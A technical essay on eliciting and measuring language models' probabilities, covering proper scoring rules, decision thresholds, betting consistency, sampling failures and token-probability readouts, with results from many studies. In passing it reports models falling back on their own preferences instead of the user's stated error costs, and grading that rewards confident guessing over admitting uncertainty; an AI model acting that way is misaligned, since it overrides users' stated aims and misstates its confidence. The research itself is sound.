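Zero-one loss treats both kinds of error alike, which few real decisions do. Let a wrong "yes" (a false positive) cost C_FP and a wrong "no" (a false negative) cost C_FN. The expected cost of "yes" is (1 − p)C_FP and that of "no" is pC_FN, so "yes" is the better answer when p is above the threshold

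τ = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Someone who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being ill should say "yes" to further tests if missing an illness is four times as bad as ordering a needless test, because the threshold for "yes" is then 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, the same person should say "no".

In an invented set of 100 claims, a model assigns probability 0.3 to 40 claims, 0.6 to another 40 and 0.85 to the last 20. Its mean probability is 53%.

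| Cost of a wrong "yes" | Cost of a wrong "no" | Threshold | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |

The share of "yes" answers falls from 100% to zero although the model's credences never change. Most questionnaires for language models specify no penalties for wrong answers, so a model's answers reflect whatever threshold its training produced. If a developer trains a new version to be more careful about accusing people, its share of "guilty" verdicts may drop even if its credence that each suspect is guilty stays the same.

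### A probability as a collection of decisions

A Brier loss can be written as a sum over many yes/no decisions, one at each threshold τ between 0 and 1. At each threshold, the penalty is τ for a wrong "yes" and 1 − τ for a wrong "no". The respondent reports a single number, q, which counts as a "yes" at every threshold up to q and a "no" at every threshold above it.

If the claim is true, the clerk's errors are the "no" answers above q. Their costs add up to the integral of 1 − τ from q to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2. If the claim is false, the errors are the "yes" answers up to q, and their costs add up to q²/2. Doubling either result gives the Brier loss:

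(q − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ ℓ_τ dτ

Here ℓ_τ is the loss from the decision at threshold τ. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a theorem by Schervish, which covers proper scoring rules for yes/no events in general. Logarithmic loss has the same form but weights each threshold by 1/(τ(1 − τ)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count much more.

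The formula also shows why a false report raises the expected loss. If a respondent believes 0.3 but reports 0, the answer is "no" at every threshold, although "yes" is better at thresholds below 0.3. Each "no" at a threshold τ below 0.3 adds 0.3 − τ to the expected loss. Doubled and added up, these increases come to 0.09, the difference between 0.30 and 0.21 in the Brier column above. Zero-one loss uses only the threshold at one half, so it penalizes a false report only if the report and the belief are on opposite sides of one half.

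Researchers can also work backwards from a model's decisions to a probability. Sun and colleagues ask a model for nine decisions about the same case, with penalties that set the threshold for answering "yes" at 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 0.9. If the model answers "yes" up to 0.3 and "no" from 0.4, its decisions imply a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Over many cases, these answers narrow the mean probability to a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with 50 for one yes/no answer per case.

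Four questions are enough to find the right interval if each one halves the remaining range. Asking all nine exposes contradictions. For example, a model that answers "no" at 0.4 and "yes" at 0.6 is not acting on any single probability.

### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

Sun and colleagues built a test in which they knew the correct probabilities. Each prompt contains a table of past cases with up to five yes/no features and a yes/no outcome, followed by a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features a case has, and the frequencies in the table match those chances exactly. In separate conversations, the model reports a probability for the new case and makes the nine decisions.

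Regret measures the quality of a decision. It is the decision's expected cost minus the expected cost of the best decision, both calculated with the true probability. Regret has two parts, belief loss and the optimization residual. Belief loss is the regret the model would have had if it had acted on its reported probability. The optimization residual is the regret of its actual decision minus the belief loss.

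For example, suppose the true probability that "yes" is correct is 0.3, and the penalty is 4 for a wrong "yes" and 6 for a wrong "no". The threshold for answering "yes" is 0.4, so "no" is the right decision, with an expected penalty of 1.8 compared with 2.8 for "yes".

| Reported probability | Decision | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
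| 0.2 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | No | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the decision is better than the model's reported probability implied, which can happen if the model used a different probability when it decided. Sun and colleagues divide each figure by the largest regret possible in that problem, so that problems with different costs can be compared.

With no features or one feature, several models that reasoned before answering, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no regret. With five features, GPT-5.5 had a total regret of 0.021 with reasoning and 0.034 without it. Without reasoning, the model estimated probabilities about as well (its belief loss was 0.015, compared with 0.017 with reasoning), but its decisions matched those estimates less often (its optimization residual rose from 0.005 to 0.019). A researcher who had recorded only the decisions could easily have concluded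 that the model's beliefs had become worse.

Some of the belief loss may reflect a reasonable disagreement about which past cases to count. The true probability uses all past cases with the same number of features as the new one, but a model could use only cases with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues used exact matches as the standard, average regret fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five.

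The nine decisions also showed how often models behaved as if they had a single probability, which should make them switch from "yes" to "no" just once. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did so in every case. Without reasoning, it did so in 82 to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. The smaller Qwen 3.6, also without reasoning, did so in 71% of cases with no features and 45% with five. In cases with a single switch, the probability implied by the decisions was close to the reported one for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all with reasoning. The gap was larger for Qwen, even though this comparison excludes its self-contradictory cases.

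A follow-up experiment tested why reports and decisions sometimes disagreed. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's decisions agreed with its reported probabilities 98.4% of the time when it gave the two in separate conversations, and 100% of the time when the prompt supplied the probability, so its few disagreements seem to come from using a slightly different probability in each conversation. Without reasoning, agreement stayed near 88% even when the prompt supplied the probability, which suggests that it had trouble applying the costs.

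### Clinical decisions and bets

In real tasks, researchers often do not know what losses a model assigns to different outcomes. Yamin and colleagues designed a test that does not require this information. A model should answer "yes" more often as its reported probability rises, whatever its threshold. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in infants. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

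Choices between "yes" and "no" passed in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and problem, all except Llama on diabetes. Choices that involved deferring had significant violations in half of the combinations, though none for GPT-5 at high effort. So for a plain yes/no choice, reported probabilities and decisions usually move together, even if the threshold is unknown. Telling a model how bad each kind of error is may not determine the threshold. Sun and colleagues cite a later paper by Yamin's group, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

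Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found much worse agreement when they asked models to bet. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and obtained each model's probability for each question, either from its token probabilities or from a number it wrote out. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and a market price and told it to bet in line with its own estimate.

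Such a bet is also a threshold decision, with the market price as the threshold. If the market puts an event at 45%, a bet on "yes" risks 45 cents to win 55, so a bettor expects to profit only if they think the event is more than 45% likely. The best bet size depends on the bettor's goal. A bettor who wants the highest expected winnings should stake everything on the favourable side. One who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on "yes" when their probability p is above the market price m.

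No model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting at all. Inability to work out a bet does not explain these results for the stronger models, since GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly in a simpler test with a fair coin and a mispriced market.

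The design leaves room for other explanations, however. The betting prompt gave the market price and asked for a fresh estimate, while the earlier prompt asked for a probability without mentioning a price. A small random change in the estimate could switch the favoured side if the first estimate was close to the price, although simply moving towards the price would not. The paper's sample prompt also shows only a bet on "yes", which may have nudged the models towards "yes".

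The models were older too. GPT-5.5's 98.4% agreement in the test by Sun and colleagues suggests that newer models with reasoning do better, although that test supplied all the relevant evidence and the Metaculus questions did not. Pal and colleagues also found that models with better-calibrated token probabilities tended to place bets less consistent with those probabilities. A correlation across only seven models is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that good calibration guarantees consistent decisions.

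### Naming a rule in a prompt

Economists who use scoring rules with people usually pay them according to their scores. A language model told "we will evaluate your answer with the Brier score" receives nothing, and its weights stay the same whatever it replies. The derivations above describe the best report for someone who cares about the score, so they may not apply to a model that gains nothing from a good one.

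In a February 2026 version of their study, Yamin and colleagues reported a test that bears on this objection. They added a sentence to the medical prompts saying that they would score the probability by squared error (the Brier rule) or by absolute error. The table shows the root-mean-square difference between the resulting reports and those under the plain prompt. The first column of figures shows the spread when they repeated the plain prompt.

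| Model | Plain prompt repeated | Squared error named | Absolute error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A model trying to minimize absolute error would have reported 0 or 1 every time. If its original reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each to the nearer end would have produced a difference of about 0.29. Reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek moved far less than that, about as much as they did on repetition. Llama's reports moved more, but by the same amount under both rules, so it was probably reacting to the extra text rather than the incentive.

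Yamin and colleagues take the stability as a good sign, since a real belief should not depend on how it will be scored. The stability also supports the objection, because the models did not treat the named rule as an incentive. But the prompts that named a rule also asked for the model's "best probability estimate", so the models may have ignored the rule because they were following that request.

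Naming a proper scoring rule in the prompt can still be useful for describing what the researcher wants. Sun and colleagues gave the model the Brier formula and explained that an honest probability earns the highest expected score, which tells the model to report a degree of belief instead of a verdict. But they did not compare this prompt with one that omits the rule, so the accuracy of the reports is not evidence that the rule helped.

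### Training on a rule

During training, by contrast, a score changes the model, because training adjusts the weights to improve the score. This applies to any scoring rule, including those chosen without confidence in mind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests behind popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

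Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. Following this instruction maximizes the expected score if a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Repeating a question with several values of t would bracket the model's confidence, as the nine decisions do.

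The same incentive is at work when developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewards based only on correctness often damage calibration, and proposes subtracting the Brier loss of the model's stated confidence from the reward for a correct answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

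p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.24. Logarithmic loss could not directly replace the Brier loss here, because the honest 60% answer would then have an expected reward of −0.07, compared with zero for the deliberately wrong answer. In experiments, training with the Brier term improved both accuracy and calibration.

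Li and colleagues apply the Brier rule directly to the numbers that a model writes. Their method, ConfTuner, has the model answer a question and then state its confidence from 0 to 100. It reads the probability w_i that the model gives to each possible number i and computes the loss

Σ_i w_i (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the answer was wrong and the model put 90% of its probability on "99" and 10% on "5", the loss is 0.88. Training lowers it by moving probability towards "5" and other low numbers. The expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right, such as "67" for a chance of two in three. Argmax then does no harm, because the single most likely token is itself a probability.

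They trained three small models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. The average expected calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral. Asking the untrained Llama model three times and averaging its stated confidence left the error at 0.28. The gains were uneven, and Qwen's error on school mathematics problems did not change.

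Training on a proper scoring rule therefore changes what models report, while naming one in a prompt seems to do little, though neither study tried both on the same model. But training is of limited use for finding out what an existing model believes. It requires questions with known answers, which rules out most questions about values, and it changes the model the researcher set out to measure.

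Sun and colleagues also tested whether better reports lead to better decisions. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to report accurate probabilities, to make good decisions, or to do both on separate examples. The table shows how regret changed on a hail-forecasting task and a task based on clinical notes when the model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

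| Trained on | Hail: belief loss | Hail: total regret | Clinical: belief loss | Clinical: total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Both | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.069 | −0.153 |

Training on probabilities made the reported probabilities much more accurate but improved the decisions only slightly. Training on decisions greatly improved the decisions but barely improved the reported probabilities. The model seems to have learned to decide directly from the evidence, without using the probability it would have reported.

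The results changed when the model had to state its probability before deciding in the same conversation. On the hail task, the improvement in total regret from training on probabilities grew from 0.024 to 0.111, because the model could use its better estimate. The improvement from training on decisions shrank from 0.184 to 0.032, presumably because the model relied on its stated probability, which was still poor. Asking for a probability just before a yes/no answer can therefore change the share of "yes" answers.

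## When repeated sampling fails to recover a model's probabilities

A researcher who wants probabilities can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers "yes" in 60 of 100 separate conversations, the researcher records 60%. When the temperature is 1 and the software can draw any token, these percentages estimate the model's output distribution, which is the probability of each answer the model could give to that prompt.

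The distribution of a model's outputs may not match the probability the model would state. If a weather forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely and 100 people ask whether it will rain, all 100 will hear "yes". Asking more often won't bring the share of "yes" answers closer to 70%. A model that always gives its best answer does the same. Keeling and Street add that even with undistorted sampling, there is no account of why a model's credences should reliably show up in the spread of its answers.

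The variation in a model's sampled answers can also be a poor measure of its uncertainty about a fact. The forecaster is uncertain, yet its answers never vary. A model doing a long calculation may make a mistake in some reasoning runs and not in others, so its answers vary even if it ends every run without any doubt. If a prompt tells a model to randomize, for example by imitating a coin toss, its answers should vary although it has no fact to be uncertain about.

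### Variation between reasoning runs

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer a is

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) P(a | r)

where r is a possible reasoning text. The text usually settles the answer, so P(a | r) is close to 0 or 1, and the count measures how often the reasoning ends at a. If every run concludes that a claim is 60% likely and therefore answers "yes", the count is 100%. If 60% of runs conclude that the claim is certainly true and the rest that it is certainly false, the count is 60%, although no run expressed any doubt.

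*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly treats the share of runs that agree on an answer as a measure of how strongly the model favours it, not as the probability that the answer is correct. That share does tend to rise with accuracy.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight reasoning models questions from 17 tasks and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Their paper, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compares this stated confidence with agreement between runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

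| Measure | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement, eight runs | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both combined, two runs | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |

Two runs with both measures ranked answers better than eight runs with either one alone, so agreement and stated confidence seem to contain partly different information. Agreement was the better measure on some tasks, including law. But the comparison covers only ranking. It doesn't show that answers with 60% agreement are right 60% of the time, which a researcher would need before averaging the figures into a total.

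In a smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared similar measures on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, but the differences were within the margin of error, and no measure was reliable enough to use alone.

### Asking for a 49% chance

When a prompt tells a model to randomize with a given probability, there are no facts to be uncertain about. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of p. If the models had complied, the share of "1" answers would have risen linearly with p.

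The share of "1" answers jumped when the requested share reached 50%, instead of rising gradually with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice in 100 calls when the requested share was 45%. The models answered "0" almost every time at 49% and "1" nearly always slightly above 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, had essentially no effect. Seven other models showed the same jump.

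The models were biased towards some words, but this affected their choices only when the requested probabilities were equal. At 50/50, Gemini favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien", and slightly favoured the option listed first. When Yang and Zhang lowered the first-listed word's probability to 49%, Gemini never chose it in any of the 11 word pairs tested.

Models' average answers came closer to the requested share when they gave several answers in one reply. With two answers and a requested share of 49%, models usually gave "0" first and "1" second, apparently to compensate for the first answer. Yang and Zhang scored the curve of average answer against requested share from 0 for the correct straight line to 1 for a perfect step. Gemini's curve scored 0.50 with two answers per reply, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

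The answers were still not independent draws. With ten answers per reply and a requested share of 15%, most models usually gave exactly one "1". Independent draws would produce exactly one about 35% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8% of its replies.

A task from genetics produced the same result without an explicit request for a probability. Laboratories measure a gene's activity by counting the short fragments of genetic material, called reads, that match it. The prompt described a read that matched genes A and B equally well, after 1,000 other reads had matched only A and 1,500 only B. The model had to assign the read so that the final results would reflect the true activity of the two genes. All five models tested calculated that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B nearly every time.

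Always choosing B gets the most reads right but makes the total wrong, as argmax labels did in the voter file. Here the models applied argmax themselves, even though the prompt asked for an accurate total and they had just written out the correct proportions.

### Where the probabilities are lost

*Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) found that models understand probability distributions better than they sample from them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined the token probabilities behind this gap. The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of target probabilities and asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target at temperature 1. On five targets with unequal or two-peaked probabilities, at least 98% of the calls returned the same answer. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, every call returned A. When the researchers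 swapped the two percentages, the model switched to B, so its answer did depend on the stated probabilities.

A higher temperature does not help because the logits of the two answers are too far apart. A 70/30 split requires them to differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, but on some targets they differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 2, a difference of 14 still gives odds of about 1,100 to 1, and reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. The sampling software worked correctly, but the model's token probabilities were far from the requested ones before sampling.

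When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in one reply, the model gave it almost perfectly. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.30. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52 when it gave one draw per call, even with step-by-step reasoning or a warning about its bias. However, this difference is only weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the prompt contained the target and the model could have copied it.

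Comparing instruction-tuned models with their base versions gives more evidence about the cause. The table lists each model's average distance from five target distributions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable samplers either, and on the 70/30 target the tuned Llama was closer than its base version. Overall, though, the tuned models were further from the target than the base models in all three families. In OLMo-2, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of post-training. Training a Qwen base model further on data other than instructions did not increase its error.

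Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found a similar difference when they asked models for a random digit. Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its base version put no more than 14% on any digit. They also showed that the larger models could turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from the requested distribution, but had no good source of randomness of their own.

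### Matching pennies with and without a random number

In some games a predictable player loses, so a good strategy has to be random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row earns k times a base prize for Top and Left, twice the base prize for Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column earns the base prize when the choices match (Top and Left, or Bottom and Right) and twice the base prize when they don't.

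In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. If Column plays Left with probability c, Top earns Row kc + (1 − c) base prizes on average, and Bottom earns c + 2(1 − c). Row is indifferent between them when c is 1/k. Column is likewise indifferent only if Row plays Top half the time, whatever k is. A larger prize for Top should therefore change how Column plays, but not how Row plays.

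Foster tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models played as Row with k set to 8 and reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% in an earlier experiment with people. In every sampled reasoning text from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium proportions and then argued for a single action.

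At k = 2, position bias alone produced totals that matched the equilibrium. As Row, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose Top exactly 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium share.

A second task told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. When the models used reasoning and the probabilities were unequal, four of the six chose the likelier letter every time, and the other two almost always did. Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. This reduced the average gap between requested and actual shares from 15.5–18.7 percentage points, depending on the model, to 0.9–3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

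The tool was less effective in the game, where models had to decide whether to randomize. Haiku used it in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when k was 4 or 8, and still overwhelmingly chose Top as Row. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their earlier choices could still earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

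### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to correct the token probabilities through training. Their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, usually identified the requested distribution correctly, but for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. Training reduced that probability to 4.1%.

The method uses reinforcement learning on groups of 64 replies to the same prompt. It cannot mark a single reply right or wrong, because any possible outcome is a valid draw. It also cannot give the whole group one score, because the algorithm rewards replies relative to the group's average, and identical scores would cancel out. Arabi and colleagues instead give a reply with outcome x the reward

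2(q(x) − f(x))

where q(x) is the target probability and f(x) is the share of the other 63 replies with the same outcome. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the group contains 60 A's and four B's, each A gets about −0.47 and each B about +0.50. Training then makes B more likely until the shares match the target.

The test of the trained model used 100 targets from types of distribution not used in training. Error in the table is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws.

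| Method | Median error | Score on MMLU | Score on following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Direct training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for matching the target | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training reduced the error by 79% on the distributions it used, excluding one difficult type, but by only 36% on new types. In a separate experiment, the model was trained on urn draws and survey answers, then tested on prompts with the stated probabilities removed, so it had to infer them from the context. The error still fell by 56 to 69%. Training can therefore make repeated answers reflect probabilities that the model infers, at least in tasks that ask for a random draw.

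### What instructed randomness shows about belief

A model's failure to imitate a 49% coin is not evidence about its beliefs, because the prompt states the probability. Both "0" and "1" are valid replies to any single call, so the failure appears only across many calls. Jang and colleagues point out that rewarding a single best answer during training favours repeating the same reply.

These experiments still bear on repeated sampling. In the genetics task, models wrote that the right share was 40% but produced a share close to zero. If a post-trained model's answers don't match a probability it has just written, even when the task calls for it, researchers have little reason to expect them to match a probability it was not asked to express. In that case, a count near 100% could reflect any credence above one half, as it could under argmax. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids discretization bias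 only if the model's output distribution still reflects its credences.

Counting sampled answers is easier to justify with base models, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated when answering factual questions directly. But a researcher studying a chatbot can't assume that its base model has the same beliefs.

### The same answer to open questions

Models also repeat themselves when many answers are equally good, a behaviour known as mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this behaviour to the human ratings used in post-training. Their short summary of the work shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke about coffee.

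They examined 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. If raters reward typicality in this way, then among equally good answers the ideal post-trained model has

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the training penalty for moving away from the base model. Raising probabilities to a power γ above one has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When γ is 5, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12. A slight lean in the base model can therefore look like a firm preference in the post-trained one, even if the researcher samples at temperature 1.

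Rewording the question can test how firm such a preference is. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. One model, Olmo-3-7B-SFT, named the monarch every time for the original prompt and in 93% of the reworded prompts. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time for the original prompt, but only 13% after rewording.

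On average, the models gave one answer more than 65% of the time on 52.8% of the prompts. Only about a quarter of these dominant answers persisted across the rewordings. The persistent ones, which the study calls deep biases, mostly came from pretraining. In the Olmo family, deep biases affected 9.8% of prompts in the base model and 12.6% after all post-training. Shallow biases, which disappeared with rewording, grew from 8.0% to 38.9% over the same stages.

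The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which raises a 60/40 split between two single-token answers to just above the 65% threshold. Fewer prompts would probably have a strong favourite at temperature 1.

Another test keeps the model's earlier answers in its context. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same questions in 30 separate conversations and then 30 times within one conversation. An answer's B-score is its share in the separate conversations minus its share in the single one. The table gives the average share of GPT-4o's most common answer.

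| Type of question | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 77% | 29% |
| State a preference | 89% | 68% |
| Difficult factual question | 68% | 39% |

Vo and colleagues interpret a large drop in an answer's share as a sign of bias, and a share that stays high as a sign of a real preference or a known fact. The share could also drop because repeating a question suggests that the user wants a different answer. Foster also showed models their earlier choices in one experiment, and several matched their counts to the requested probability. When that probability was one half, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. A more even share within one conversation may therefore show that the model is balancing its answers, and need not be closer to its credence.

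### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for the distribution itself with a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one. If asked for a distribution, it tends to give the most typical distribution, which they argue is close to what the base model learned. The model may still give its most likely reply, but that reply contains several options and their probabilities.

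In creative writing, the method made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Direct requests for a US state repeatedly returned California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for each state, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that this comparison measures something other than belief. Every state is a correct answer to "Name a US state", so a high number for California reflects how often people write about it, not the chance that a claim is true. For questions with one right answer, the paper cites experiments in which models assigned several candidate answers probabilities that added up to one. This improved the Brier score and calibration on several sets of questions but made both worse for one small model on olympiad mathematics.

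Verbalized sampling's gain in variety may come mostly from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones under the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. But a plain list contains no probabilities, so it can't replace verbalized sampling for measuring them.

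The accuracy of written probabilities varies by model. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o described stated distributions almost exactly. Arabi and colleagues tested a much smaller model and found that its written probabilities were as inaccurate as its draws, with a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target.

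## Token probabilities and stated confidence as measures of belief

A researcher can also get a probability from a single reply, either by computing it from the model's output layer or by asking the model to write a number. Both methods avoid the 50% threshold that makes yes/no totals misleading. But they often give different probabilities for the same claim, and each has biases that remain when the results are averaged.

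### Four ways to read a probability

The simplest token probability comes from a multiple-choice question. The prompt lists the options by letter and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Other tokens get some probability too, so researchers usually divide by the total for the letters. With two options, A gets

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If "A" has a probability of 45%, "B" 30% and everything else 25%, then A's share of the probability on the two letters is 60%. This share measures how the model weighs the listed options against each other, and it would be the same if both letters had a tenth of those probabilities.

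Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the probabilities large base models assigned to answer options were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose too rarely.

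When a question has no listed options, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, each one given the tokens before it. The product is the probability that the model writes that exact answer, so an answer with many wordings splits its probability among them. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Longer answers also get lower products, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For three tokens at 50%, 90% and 90%, the product is 41% and the geometric mean is 74%. The geometric mean makes short and long answers easier to compare, but it is not the probability of any event, and the geometric means of rival answers can add up to more than 100%.

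Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. The model first proposes an answer. In a second prompt, the researcher shows the model that answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). This measures whether the model accepts the answer, rather than how likely the model is to write it. Without examples in the prompt, most values were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved calibration. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

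Finally, the model can write its confidence as a number. The number is text like any other, so it is also a categorical answer. When the model writes "70%", the output layer may have given "60%" almost as much probability.

| Reading | What adds up to one | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | The letters listed in the prompt | Token probabilities |
| Whole answer | All texts the model could write | Token probabilities |
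| P(True) | "True" and "False" for one answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Nothing | The reply only |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute its token probabilities. For other models, the company decides whether to provide them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that do not. Without token probabilities, researchers can often use only stated confidence and repeated sampling.

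### When the first token is not the answer

Reading a model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters assumes that its reply would start with a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this assumption on six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They compared the option letter most likely to be the first token with the option the model chose in its full reply. On 414 questions from opinion surveys, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 13.3% for the largest. On the MMLU exam, the smallest Llama model scored 41.0% when graded on its full replies and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens.

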